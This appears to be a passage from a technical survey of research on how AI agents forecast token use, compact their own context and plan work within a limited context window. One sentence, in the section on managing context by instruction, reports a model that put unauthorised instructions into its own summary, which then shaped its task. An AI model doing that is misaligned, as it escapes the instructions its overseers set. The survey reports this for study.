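Predicting the length of a single answer is easier, because the model can adjust what it writes to match its prediction. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) summarises earlier work of this kind. SelfBudgeter trains models to predict how many tokens a question needs. TALE, which gives the model a token budget for its reasoning, cut token use by 68% and lowered accuracy by less than 5%, though models often exceeded tight budgets. An agent has less control over its total token use, because it can't decide how much text a tool returns or how many bugs a program has.

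### Stopping runs that will fail

Even late and unreliable warnings can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible". The table gives the percentage of tokens this would have saved on failed runs.

| Model | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 90.9 | 64.1 |
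| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 48.0 | 50.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 45.2 | 74.3 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.4 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 85.4 | 38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5 | 10.8 | 29.1 | 41.9 | 28.2 |

A single warning is enough to end a run, so savings can be this large even though models recognise failure so late. If a model wrongly calls a doomed task possible 70% of the time, and each answer is independent, it will give at least one warning within five turns in 83% of runs. A model's answers are surely related from one turn to the next, so the true figure is lower.

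The rule also ends some runs that would have succeeded, which lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These losses were very uneven. No model gave a false warning on SWE-bench, but GPT-5.2 gave 176 in Warehouse. Each run had at most ten estimates, so the rule would have ended at least 18 of the 64 runs that met their targets.

The savings also don't account for the computation needed to produce the estimates. To get a warning in time, the harness has to request an estimate after every turn, even in successful runs, and the model reads the whole history each time. Prompt caching reduces this computation, and asking every tenth turn would reduce it further, but some warnings would then come later.

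### Training a model to forecast

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates for a simpler version of Sokoban. Training on examples with the correct answers raised its accuracy at telling possible from impossible cases from 25.5% to about 90%. The share of its intervals that contained the true value rose less, from 10.5% before training to 47% after further training with reinforcement learning. The midpoint of the interval was then typically off by 28%.

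The share can rise above 47% if the intervals are wider. When the training examples used intervals of 1,000 tokens either side of the true value, up to 97% of the model's intervals contained it. But an interval that wide covers most of the 2,500-token budget, so it hardly narrows the estimate.

In other environments, the same training worked better or failed entirely. The true value fell within 56.7% of the trained model's intervals in Search-R1, 78.5% in Warehouse and none in SWE-bench, where nearly half of the model's answers weren't in a valid format. Models trained in one environment kept only 17% to 36% of their score in another. They evidently learned something specific to the kind of task, which is a problem for an agent that has to handle any task a user gives it.

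### From tokens spent to room in the window

BAGEN's token measure counts every new token once and never subtracts any. When an agent removes nothing from its context, this total equals the context's growth, so a good forecast of it would also show whether the rest of the task will fit.

Once the harness removes text, a correct forecast of the tokens a task will add is not enough to tell whether the task will fit in the window. Suppose the agent at turn 40 correctly forecasts another 20 turns and 60,000 tokens, but has room for only 45,000. Without any clearing, it will run out. If the harness keeps just the ten latest tool outputs, and outputs make up 84% of each turn as they did in SWE-agent, the context will hold about 69,000 tokens when the task is done, which fits in the window.

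Whether a task fits in the window also depends on the order of the work. A remaining total of 60,000 tokens could be twenty small outputs that the harness can clear as it goes, or one log file that has to fit all at once. An agent therefore needs to forecast its peak context, but BAGEN doesn't require this forecast.

The study may also understate how well models can forecast, because all five ran with reasoning turned off or set low and with at most 800 tokens per reply. Newer models, or the same ones allowed to reason longer, could well do better.

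### Dividing a budget between problems

An agent that knows exactly how much of its budget remains can still use it badly. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems at once with one shared budget. Each set had three problems that usually take short answers, two that take longer ones and one that takes a very long one, but the problems weren't labelled by expected length. There were 50 sets each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning.

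In one version, models answered without tools and had a budget of output tokens. In the other, they worked as agents in a shell with a limited number of actions and a running display of how many they had used and how many were left. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit.

The researchers also ran every problem alone at several budget levels, five times each, to find out how well each model could have done. They used the success rates to calculate the best way to divide the budget. This ideal division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 combinations of model, version, budget and subject, and tied in the other.

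The ideal division relies on hindsight, so some gap is unavoidable. A simpler comparison gives each problem a sixth of the budget. At the 80% level without tools, three of the six models did worse than this equal split. However, the equal split gets several chances at each problem, because a problem counts as solved if any of the separate attempts solved it within that problem's share of the budget.

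With the 20% budget, models most often missed a solvable problem because they had used the whole budget on others. With the 80% budget, they more often stopped after making some progress, even though they had enough left to continue. Having six problems in the context was not the main reason they lost points. When Wang and colleagues showed two of the models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, accuracy fell by about one percentage point on average.

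The agents with the running display came closer to the ideal than models without tools in 27 of 36 comparisons, but they also had a shell, so the display may not explain the difference. For three models with the 20% budget, Wang and colleagues tried using simple fixed rules to divide up the actions. At least one rule beat the model's own choices in six of nine combinations of model and subject, but no single rule was best in every subject.

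## Can agents learn to manage their own context?

Compressing context at a fixed threshold can interrupt a subtask. An agent that decides for itself when and what to compress could pick a better moment. Small models have learned to do this through training, and some of the strongest current models do it after reading one paragraph of instructions. This can help an agent solve more tasks when its context window is very small, while in large windows the clearest benefit so far is lower cost.

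### Making room before the output arrives

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBudget*, trained a search agent to make room for each new result before reading it. The harness runs the search but holds back the result and shows the agent only its size. The agent therefore decides from the state

$$b_t = (s_t,\; B - |C_t|,\; |o_t|),$$

where $s_t$ is its reasoning so far, $B - |C_t|$ is the room remaining under the limit $B$, and $|o_t|$ is the size of the waiting output. The history consists of segments, and the agent can keep them all, merge some of them into a summary, or merge them all. The harness then loads the result.

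Suppose the limit is 8,192 tokens. The harness sets aside 1,000 as a safety margin, which leaves 7,192. The context holds 800 tokens of instructions and questions and four segments of 1,200 tokens each, and a 3,000-token result is waiting to be added.

| Choice | Context after loading | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 8,600 | None (1,408 over) |
| Merge the oldest segment into 250 tokens | 7,650 | None (458 over) |
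| Merge the two oldest into 400 tokens | 6,600 | 592 |
| Merge all four into 700 tokens | 4,500 | 2,692 |

Merging two segments keeps the two latest in full, but the agent will probably have to compress again before the next result. Merging all four leaves more room but risks losing details, and the agent cannot recover the original text.

In the one run that Wu and colleagues describe step by step, the agent kept everything when 45.7% of the usable context was free, merged three segments at 30.6% and merged everything at 28.7%. The last two figures are so close that something other than the amount of free context may explain why the agent merged more the second time.

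The agent learned by reinforcement learning on tasks that each combined two factual questions. If $R$ is the score for the answers, the reward is

$$\tilde{R} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } |C_t| \le B \text{ at every turn}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that answers both questions correctly but exceeds the token limit once receives no reward. Every token in an attempt gets the same training signal, so the agent needs many attempts to learn which decisions lead to overflow. During training, Wu and colleagues lowered the limit in steps from 8,192 tokens to 4,096.

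### Results at 8,000 tokens

The tests combined up to 32 questions in one task. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how many words it shares with the correct one. The table gives total scores for Qwen3-30B with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Trained? | 2 questions | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | No | 0.938 | 2.078 | 0.931 | 0.208 |
| Full history (Search-R1) | Yes, to search | 1.013 | 3.310 | 1.949 | 0.998 |
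| Summary when the window is full | No | 0.916 | 2.456 | 2.992 | 2.848 |
| ContextBudget | No | 0.474 | 0.098 | 0.170 | 0.208 |
| ContextBudget | Yes | 1.032 | 3.587 | 6.255 | 4.545 |

With 16 questions, the trained agent scored 6.255 out of 16, about twice as much as an untrained agent that summarised when its window was full. Because only one of the two was trained, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from deciding when to compress. MEM1, an agent trained to rewrite its memory on every turn, is a better comparison. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, MEM1 scored 2.391 on 16 questions and ContextBudget scored 4.011.

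Lowering the limit during training mattered a great deal. When Wu and colleagues kept it at 8,192 tokens throughout, the 7B agent scored only 1.391 on 16 questions. It had almost stopped compressing after the first third of training, probably because it didn't need to. In tests, two-question tasks peaked at only about 2,000 tokens.

These results come from tests on short factual questions, with older open models and limits of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. On BrowseComp-Plus, which has harder research questions, the trained 30B agent answered 14.7% correctly, compared with 13.7% for the agent with summaries. Wu and colleagues didn't test coding, where an agent may need an exact line from much earlier.

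### Three other ways to decide what stays

*ACM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) also trained the agent to manage its own context. *CarryOn* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to choose the text, and *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) relied on instructions alone.

| Method | Who decides | What trains or guides the decision | Can removed text return? | Main result |
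|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBudget | The agent, before a result loads | Answer score, or zero after an overflow | No | 6.3 points out of 16, compared with 3.0 for summaries |
| ACM | The agent, at any time | Corrections from a larger model | Yes, if the agent asks | 72.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 57.0% for full history |
| CarryOn | A small separate model, while the agent writes short notes | Which earlier text successful runs used later | Yes, automatically | 75.7% on average, compared with 62.4% for full history |
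| CTXAgent | The agent, at any time | One paragraph of instructions | Yes, if the agent asks | 43% lower cost with Claude Opus 5.5, at nearly the same score |

ACM gives the agent two tools. One summarises everything since the last summary and saves the original messages to disk, and the other answers questions about the saved messages. To create training examples, a much larger model reviewed failed runs alongside the correct answers. It added a summary step where the agent was repeating itself without making progress, and replaced summary steps that came too early with a search or a final answer.

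The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3.5-9B solved:

| Version | BrowseComp-Plus | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 57.0 | 36.7 | 48.9 |
| Summary at a threshold (ACON) | 61.4 | 38.0 | 48.0 |
| ACM, untrained | 63.5 | 40.5 | 50.8 |
| ACM, trained | 72.7 | 42.5 | 53.0 |

Part of the gain on research questions before training may come from the prompt rather than from memory management. The prompt used with the ACM tools included an instruction to keep searching when unsure, and the basic prompt used with the full history didn't. The agent made 20 tool calls per BrowseComp-Plus question without the ACM tools, 31 with them before training, and 46 with them after training.

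In CarryOn, the agent has much less to decide. It keeps notes of up to 128 words and punctuation marks on what it has done and what comes next. A model with 0.6 billion parameters then chooses which pieces of earlier tool output to show the agent, normally up to about 4,000 tokens. This model was trained on successful runs to pick the earlier text that the agent later used. As in ContextRender, text that is left out can return later, which happened in 40% of runs.

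The agent's notes seem to matter more than the trained selector. With Claude Sonnet 5, the full CarryOn system solved 134 of the 168 AppWorld tasks. When the most recent text replaced the selector's choices, the agent solved 128. Without the notes, it solved 111. Each result comes from a single run, so the six-task difference could be due to chance. CarryOn also needs a newly trained selector for each benchmark, although different agents can then share it.

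### Managing context by instruction

CTXAgent's first tool replaces earlier history with a summary the agent writes, and its second replaces individual tool outputs with one-line notes. Under its instructions, the agent should compact when it finishes a substantial piece of work and must preserve the user's facts and standing instructions. The instructions also include a warning that every rewrite invalidates the prompt cache.

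Busch and colleagues tested seven models in sessions of 101 to 115 turns that mixed programming exercises with scientific coding problems. The table compares three sessions without the tools and three with them. The score is how many of the solvable steps in the scientific problems the model got right.

| Model | Compactions / smaller clean-ups | Cost per session, without → with | Steps out of 80, without → with |
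|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 / 2 | $8.37 → $4.80 | 80 → 77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 / 17 | $7.30 → $5.03 | 72 → 71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 / 10 | $60.39 → $31.61 | 76 → 71 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 / 46 | $19.14 → $19.46 | 69 → 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 / 0 | $5.37 → $4.50 | 73 → 65 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 / 16 | $2.72 → $2.71 | 49 → 50 |
| Muse Wonder | 0 / 38 | $14.35 → $17.16 | 56 → 53 |

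Without the tools, contexts reached 230,000 to 430,000 tokens, which fit within the window of a million. The test therefore measures whether managing context saves money without hurting the work. Opus 5.5 and Sol did save money without doing worse work. Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never compacted their contexts. On a harder set of tasks, Opus 5.5 and Sol scored slightly higher with the tools, but Fable 5.1 scored lower. With so few sessions, differences of a few steps could be chance.

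Frequent compaction can also waste money. In one 212-turn session, Sol wrote such long summaries in CTXAgent that it produced five times as much output as in Codex, which compacts at a threshold. The session cost $26.29 in CTXAgent and $12.14 in Codex.

All the planted facts survived in CTXAgent's sessions, and in the mixed sessions most models followed the standing rules in over 99% of replies. Much less was lost than after the ordinary compaction described earlier, possibly because the instructions named exactly what to keep. But an agent that writes its own context can also add things that don't belong there. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report of a model that put unauthorised instructions into its own summary, which then affected how it did the task.

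### Is training necessary?

CTXAgent's results suggest that a strong model needs only instructions to manage its own context, but the untrained version of ContextBudget scored almost nothing. Model strength is one likely explanation for the difference. Shao and colleagues let models edit their context as a file, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. On BrowseComp-Plus, the untrained Qwen3.6-27B did better with this method than when its context was summarized at a threshold. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B did worse, scoring 28.8% with file editing and 34.7% with summaries.

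However, model strength doesn't explain ContextBudget's results. Its untrained 7B agent scored 1.179 on 16 questions, about seven times the untrained 30B agent's 0.170. On two-question tasks, which hardly ever need compression, the 30B agent scored half as much with ContextBudget as with its full history. That suggests it had trouble with the extra step itself, perhaps with the required reply format, so its score on 16 questions is weak evidence about whether models need training to judge what to keep.

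The type of task also matters, but the size of the window probably makes more difference. An agent that never compacts in a million-token window just costs more to run, while in an 8,000-token window it soon runs out of room. As for task type, CTXAgent's sessions consist of many separate tasks, so the agent can often tell when it no longer needs earlier material. This is harder with a single research question, since any document may turn out to matter. But ContextBudget's tasks also consist of separate questions, and an agent could reduce each finished one to its answer, so the type of task doesn't explain the failure there either.

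Better instructions can help smaller models as well. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted open models at regular intervals to decide whether to summarise. The prompt listed conditions for summarising, such as having just finished a subtask, and the model had to quote evidence that they applied. Across three sets of research questions, GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters, scored 46.4% with the list of conditions, compared with 41.5% with summaries at a fixed threshold and 41.0% when it could summarise at any time.

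*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) argues that giving an agent information about its context can also replace some training. The paper's harness shows the agent the size and age of each block of text and the room remaining, and lets it move blocks to files that it can read again. With no training, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on LOCA-bench from 22.7% to 50.7%. When the context is too full, the harness also blocks all other tools until the agent makes room. Some of the gain may come from that rule and from the saved files rather than from the information.

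Training agents to manage their context has improved results where researchers have tried it. *AutoCompact* (2026) trained a coding agent to compact its context at suitable moments, such as after finding the cause of a bug and before fixing it. The trained agent solved fewer tasks when the harness ignored its requests to compact, so at least part of the benefit came from compaction itself.

But training also helps agents that don't choose when to compress. After reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues' 9B model scored 42.5% when it edited its own context and 42.1% when its context was summarised at a set threshold. Managing its own context no longer made a clear difference to the model's accuracy, though it reduced computation by 39%. If training would have improved ContextBudget's summarising agent as much, the gap between 2.992 and 6.255 overstates the value of letting the agent decide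 when to compress.

### The same model, with different instructions

Claude Opus 5.5 compacted three or four times per session in CTXAgent, but it edited its context in only 4% of tasks in a test by NVIDIA. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a tool for replacing part of their history with a summary and told them to consider using it only once the context was 85% full. When Opus was warned that its context was nearly full, it usually gave its answer and stopped. Without the 85% instruction, it compacted regularly, typically at 16% full when the limit was 128,000 tokens. Opus was evidently able to use the tool, and whether it did depended on the wording of its instructions.

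Early compaction can lower scores. Without the 85% instruction, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also compacted much sooner. At limits of 128,000 tokens or more, they scored about eight points lower than when the harness compacted for them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable change.

GPT-6.1 Sol gained the most from the tool. On questions about US government finances, with a 32,000-token limit, it scored 56% when it managed its own context and 21% when the harness did. Kimi K3 scored 43% and 41%. Since Kimi scored about twice as high as GPT under the harness's rule, GPT's large gain probably reflects both how well it used the tool and how poorly the rule suited it. The rule always kept the ten latest events in full, which can fill much of a 32,000-token context when the agent reads long documents. The advantage of self-management shrank at larger limits.

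### Knowing the size only after the search

ContextBudget's agent can make exactly enough room for a search result because the search has already run and the harness has measured the result. By then, the agent can't narrow the search, refuse the result or load only part of it. If a command prints the 90,000-token log from the earlier examples, the log won't fit into 8,192 tokens even if the agent merges every segment. A harness could add offloading for such cases, but the agent chooses only what happens to the older text.

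Seeing the size in advance made little difference in their tests. With the 7B model, it raised the score from 3.972 to 4.011 on 16 questions and from 2.818 to 2.938 on 32. Search results in these tasks may be similar enough in length that the agent can leave about the right amount of room without being told. The size would matter more to a coding agent, whose next command might print one line or a whole log. An estimate would help that agent most before it runs the command, when it can still choose a command that prints less.

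## What would planning around limited context require?

Context-aware execution planning means choosing and ordering actions with an eye to how much of the context window each will use. Clearing, compaction and folding work on text the agent has already received, so the harness can count its tokens. A planner has to choose between actions before their outputs exist. Even Wu and colleagues' ContextBudget agent doesn't do this.

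### One task, three plans

Suppose the agent from the earlier examples has room for 165,000 tokens of history and has to replace an outdated function in 40 files of 6,000 tokens each. The table counts only what the agent reads, because its edits use about the same number of tokens in every plan.

| Plan | What enters the context | Most room needed in one window |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file in full | 40 files of 6,000 tokens | 240,000 (overflows at file 28) |
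| Search, then read the relevant passages | 3,000 for the search, 24,000 for passages, 9,000 for six short test reports | 36,000 |
| Give ten files to each of four subagents | Ten files of 6,000 tokens per subagent | 60,000 |

The agent needs only the number and size of the files to judge the first plan. A directory listing provides both in a few hundred tokens, so the agent can rule the plan out before opening a file. If it doesn't check, it discovers that the plan won't work at file 28, after using 162,000 tokens.

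The second plan needs the least room but depends on the most assumptions. The agent has to know what to search for, and the search has to find every use of the function, including uses under another name. About 600 tokens per file have to be enough for a safe edit. The test reports also have to be short, which is the riskiest assumption because nobody has run the tests yet. The plan has room for one 90,000-token report but not two. A scoped command that prints only the failures would remove most of that risk.

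The third plan works if the files can change independently. If the new function needs a shared setting, the main agent has to choose that setting before starting the subagents.

The agent can test some of these assumptions before committing to the second plan. Reading three files in full would take only 18,000 tokens and show whether short passages are enough.

### Stating the problem

There is no standard formal definition of this kind of planning, so the following formula is only an illustration. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen after turn $t$, $a_{t+1}$ its next action and $o_{t+1}$ the size of that action's output. As before, $W$ is the window, $C_t$ the context and $R$ the reserve. The agent looks for a way of choosing actions, $\pi$, that solves

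$$\max_{\pi}\ \Pr(\text{success}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\left(o_{t+1} > W - C_t - R \mid h_t, a_{t+1}\right) \le \delta \ \text{ at every step.}$$

In words, the agent maximises its chance of success while keeping the risk of overflow at each step below a set level $\delta$.

Average output sizes are not enough to check that condition. Suppose a test run prints 2,000 tokens 95% of the time and 90,000 the other 5%. The average is 6,400, which fits easily if 50,000 tokens are free, but the risk of overflow is 5%. If the allowed risk $\delta$ is 1%, the agent would have to save the output to a file instead of printing it.

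The risk of overflow also accumulates across steps. If each step of a 100-step task has an independent 1% chance of overflow, the chance of at least one overflow is 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a $\delta$ of about 0.05%, unless the harness can recover from an overflow.

The right value for $W$ is uncertain too. *Context Compaction Theory* distinguishes the hard limit from an effective window, beyond which context rot degrades the model's reasoning too much. The effective window is often much smaller than the hard limit, but reasoning declines gradually, so any exact figure is partly a choice.

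Mathematicians have studied related problems for decades. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) cites work on decision problems that limit the probability of breaking a constraint, and on others where each choice depends on the remaining budget. In the paper's version, actions draw on a budget that can only shrink. An agent can free up room in a context window by clearing or compacting it, so a planner also has to decide when to do so.

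### Predicting the size of an output

An agent can check some sizes before it reads anything, such as the length of a file or the number of rows in a table. It has to estimate the size of build output, test output and web pages. In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues asked models to estimate only the total still to come, and even the best model's intervals usually didn't contain it on coding tasks.

Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, forecast token use with small statistical models trained on recorded runs. They describe any stretch of a run by three numbers: its model calls $n$, the growth in context $g$, and the tokens $b$ used beyond rereading the context it started with. If stretch B follows stretch A, the combined value of $b$ is

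$$b_A + b_B + n_B\,g_A.$$

The last term is the cost of rereading in B what A added, such as the 90,000-token log in the earlier example.

The tests covered 11,712 runs by six models. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, forecasts made before the run were off by 144,000 tokens on average, only slightly better than the model's own estimates, which were off by 152,000. Forecasts made during the run were off by 80,000, compared with 126,000 for the model's estimates. In tests with repeated runs, the 90% intervals for remaining token use contained the true value 91% of the time, but they were 379,000 tokens wide on average. These totals include tokens the model reread, so they can't be compared directly with the space left in the context window.

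The forecasts are also less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. On a new kind of task, the forecaster's errors during a run were 47% larger than those of the model's own estimates, but after the forecaster had seen 20 tasks of that kind, they were 15% smaller.

A planner also has to compare actions the agent might take, such as printing a log and searching it. TokenCast instead forecasts how many tokens the agent will probably use if it carries on as usual. Ouyang and colleagues leave steering runs with these forecasts to future work, but they did test a rule for stopping early by replaying recorded runs. The rule used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed limit, and as many runs reached their recorded end. The replay didn't measure whether the tasks were solved.

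### Planning the prompt like a database query

*ContextPipe* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of the context itself. It uses a method from databases, which estimate how much data each step of a query will produce and choose a way to run the query within the available memory. Before each request, the program lists the parts the prompt could contain, with their estimated sizes. It also reserves room for the reply, based on past replies from the same model to the same kind of request. It normally reserves the length that 75% of those replies stayed under, and raises this to 95% after an overflow.

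The program then adds the reserve to the current input and divides the sum by the input limit. At 60% it removes descriptions of tools the agent is unlikely to need, at 75% it clears the oldest tool outputs, and at 90% it drops whole turns. In the run shown, it removed tool descriptions at 20% and cleared old outputs at 31%, so that test evidently used lower thresholds.

Xu and colleagues compared the program with leaving the history unchanged on three bug-fixing tasks, run three times each with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Input tokens fell by 30% and model calls by 17%, but input that missed the cache more than doubled. They calculate that the method saves money only if cached tokens cost more than 14.5% as much as fresh ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's cached tokens cost 5% as much, so at its prices the method would have raised the cost of input in this test by over a third.

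ContextPipe plans what goes into the next prompt, but the agent still chooses its actions without regard to how much output they will produce. If the agent prints a huge log, the program can only deal with it afterwards.

### Dividing the room between subtasks

For money, a planner can estimate how much each part of a task would gain from a larger share. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, did this for a coding process with four phases: planning, breaking down the problem, writing code and refining it. A model estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach half of its potential quality, and how many to reach 90%. From these, the program fits a curve of diminishing returns,

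$$f(x) = a\,(1 - e^{-bx}),$$

where $x$ is the money spent on the phase, $a$ its highest possible quality and $b$ how quickly it gets there. It then divides the budget so that the last cent adds equally to every phase that receives money. With half the usual spending on 150 programming problems, the better of two versions kept 94.4% of the original quality, compared with 88.1% when a model divided the money directly. These runs used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and stronger models might divide the money better on their own.

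*Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler rule, capping the number of tool calls in each segment of a task. This also limits context use.

The window shouldn't be divided this way if the subtasks run one after another. When the harness removes a subtask's details after it finishes, the next subtask can use the same room, so giving each of four subtasks a quarter of the window would leave most of it empty. Only the material that has to be kept after a subtask finishes reduces the room for later ones.

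### Choosing the order

What has to remain also makes the order important. Let $w_i$ be the most room that subtask $i$ needs while it runs, and $r_i$ the size of what it leaves behind. The peak over the whole sequence is

$$\max_i \left( w_i + \sum_{j<i} r_j \right).$$

Suppose tracing a bug needs 150,000 tokens and leaves a 2,000-token finding, while reading a specification needs 40,000 and leaves 30,000 that the agent has to keep. If the agent traces the bug first, the history peaks at 150,000 tokens. If it reads the specification first, the peak is 180,000, which doesn't fit in 165,000. When subtasks don't depend on each other, the agent can keep the peak lowest by starting with the one that frees the most room when it ends, which is the one with the largest $w_i - r_i$.

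Long tasks seem to offer more freedom of this kind. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, a model labelled which earlier turns each turn depended on. Runs with under 25,000 tokens of context averaged 1.3 calls at each level of the resulting dependency graph, and runs with over 100,000 averaged 2.7. Calls at the same level don't depend on each other, so an agent could reorder them or keep them in separate contexts.

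Existing schedulers order work for speed. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) groups software tasks into waves, so that each task depends only on earlier waves and agents can do a whole wave in parallel. Each task has a best, expected and worst-case duration, but no estimate of how much context it will use. Each task also lists the files to modify, and adding up their sizes would give a rough first estimate. *PeakBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify which tool calls depend on each other and schedule them within the capacity of the computers that run them. A computing job usually releases its memory when it finishes, whereas a tool output stays in the context until something removes it.

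A simple instruction may achieve part of this. Busch and colleagues told their CTXAgent to choose its reading tool by file size. One tool prints files that fit in a single call, and others summarise or extract from large or unfamiliar ones. The researchers also told the agent to put independent calls in one reply to save requests. This saves money, but the agent receives all the outputs before it can react to the first, which makes an overflow more likely.

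### Keeping the plan usable

A plan from the start of a long task may be gone by the time the agent needs it. Pinning it in the context seems an obvious solution, but Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, found that this wasn't enough in ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a plan early on, and the harness then removed older messages in different ways. Each version had 150 runs:

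| What stayed in the context | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| System prompt and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same as the second row, plus occasional reminders | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan made no clear difference, probably because the agent had lost its record of what it had done and seen. A plan to find a mug doesn't help much if the agent has forgotten which cupboards it has searched. The records don't allow error margins to be calculated, and keeping only four messages discards more than most compaction does, so the size of the drop may differ elsewhere.

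Mehta and Datta also replayed runs with and without the plan and compared the model's internal activity before each action. The difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. This drop doesn't show that the model forgot the plan, because both histories included the first action, which already reflected the plan. With Qwen3, however, the difference grew during the run.

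In the 40-file task, the agent would therefore need a list of finished files and test results along with the plan. According to *Spine* (2026), a coding agent without such a record may repeat inspections and reload the same source code after its history is compressed. The paper's remedy, which resembles context folding, replaces finished subtasks with their results and keeps the details of unfinished ones.

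### Changing the plan

Suppose the agent chooses to search first, but the first ten passages take 5,000 tokens each instead of 600. At that rate, the other thirty would need 150,000 tokens, but only 112,000 remain. If the agent keeps to the plan, it will overflow its context at file 33. After the tenth file, it can still avoid this by handing the rest to subagents or by starting to clear finished files from its context.

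*COMPASS* (Wan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model that monitors the agent for loops, misused tools and signs that the task is finished, and can interrupt it. A third model then writes a short brief for a fresh start. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this system scored 35.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 29.8% for a single agent that had tools for reviewing its reasoning and managing its context. A context-aware version would also need to interrupt the agent when outputs are much larger than forecast.

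Budget-aware tree search compares several lines of work and can switch between them. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng et al., 2026) uses a model to score each step by how much progress it made. If $V$ is a step's accumulated score and $r$ is the share of the budget left, the chance of continuing from that step is proportional to $V^{1/r}$. If two steps score 0.8 and 0.4, the better one is chosen 67% of the time when the budget is full and 94% of the time when a quarter is left. On four sets of questions that take several searches, this method did better with a small budget than independent parallel attempts did with four times as much.

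The budget covers tool calls and output tokens, not context size. The same rule would work less well for context, because an agent running short of space can often clear some and continue exploring.

### Learning to work within a limit

Budget-conditioned rewards train the agent to make all these choices itself. Lamb and colleagues trained small Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld and a simple grid game, showing them their total and remaining budget at every turn. They compared eleven training objectives, including these four:

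| Objective | What happens when an attempt exceeds the budget | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Trunc | Training stops the attempt at the limit | 7.56 points |
| Gate-Neg | It continues but scores −1 | 6.00 points |
| Gate | It continues but scores 0 | 3.33 points |
| Dual | It continues, with penalties for how often and how far attempts overrun | 2.92 points |

The gap is in the share of tasks solved within the budget. Letting attempts continue past the limit probably helps because the model can learn from the overrun. A context limit could work the same way if developers set it well below the model's real window.

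The trained agents adapted to a new set of tasks and to budgets they hadn't seen in training. But the budgets limited steps, tool calls or the tokens the agent wrote, and didn't count text returned by tools, so the training didn't discourage agents from printing long logs. When steps were tightly limited, the agents made more tool calls per turn, which can fill the context window faster.

Giving an agent explicit probabilities can also improve its choices. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a game with a prize in one of three boxes. Checking a box multiplies the eventual reward by a discount, so the agent should guess once the probability of its best box exceeds the discount. If the discount is 0.5 and one box has a 60% chance of holding the prize, the agent should guess that box immediately. The model followed the best strategy in 94% of games when given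 the probabilities and 23% when it wasn't.

Some of that gap is inevitable, since no agent could reliably find the best strategy without the probabilities. The model could apply them, but only with thinking turned on. In a more realistic task, which involved reading data files in unknown formats, adding estimated probabilities to training raised the average reward only from 0.259 to 0.268.

These tests represent spending as a discount for each action. A harness could supply similar information about context, for instance that one in twenty past runs of a test command printed over 50,000 tokens.

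### Is such planning necessary?

Simpler methods already solve the 40-file task. If the harness keeps only the ten latest tool outputs, the agent can read every file in full and never hold more than 60,000 tokens of file content. A million-token window would hold all 40 files at once. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) argues more generally that a task's length and the context it needs are separate, and that a harness can enable an agent to complete a long task with a short context.

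Qi and colleagues reply that larger windows and better compaction only postpone overflow. That is true of a run that never ends, but for most tasks, postponing overflow until the work is finished is enough.

Recovering lost text often takes little work as well. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* points out that retrieving a saved output takes only one tool call. But the agent has to know that something is missing, and if nothing was saved, repeating the step may not be safe. For example, if the agent lost the confirmation that an email was sent, rerunning the command could send it twice.

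Planning can also save money even when everything fits in the context window. If the agent reads one file, passage or test report per turn, reading the 40 files in full takes about 6.3 million input tokens in total, while searching first takes about 1.6 million. A general instruction to read narrowly might achieve most of that saving without any forecasts.

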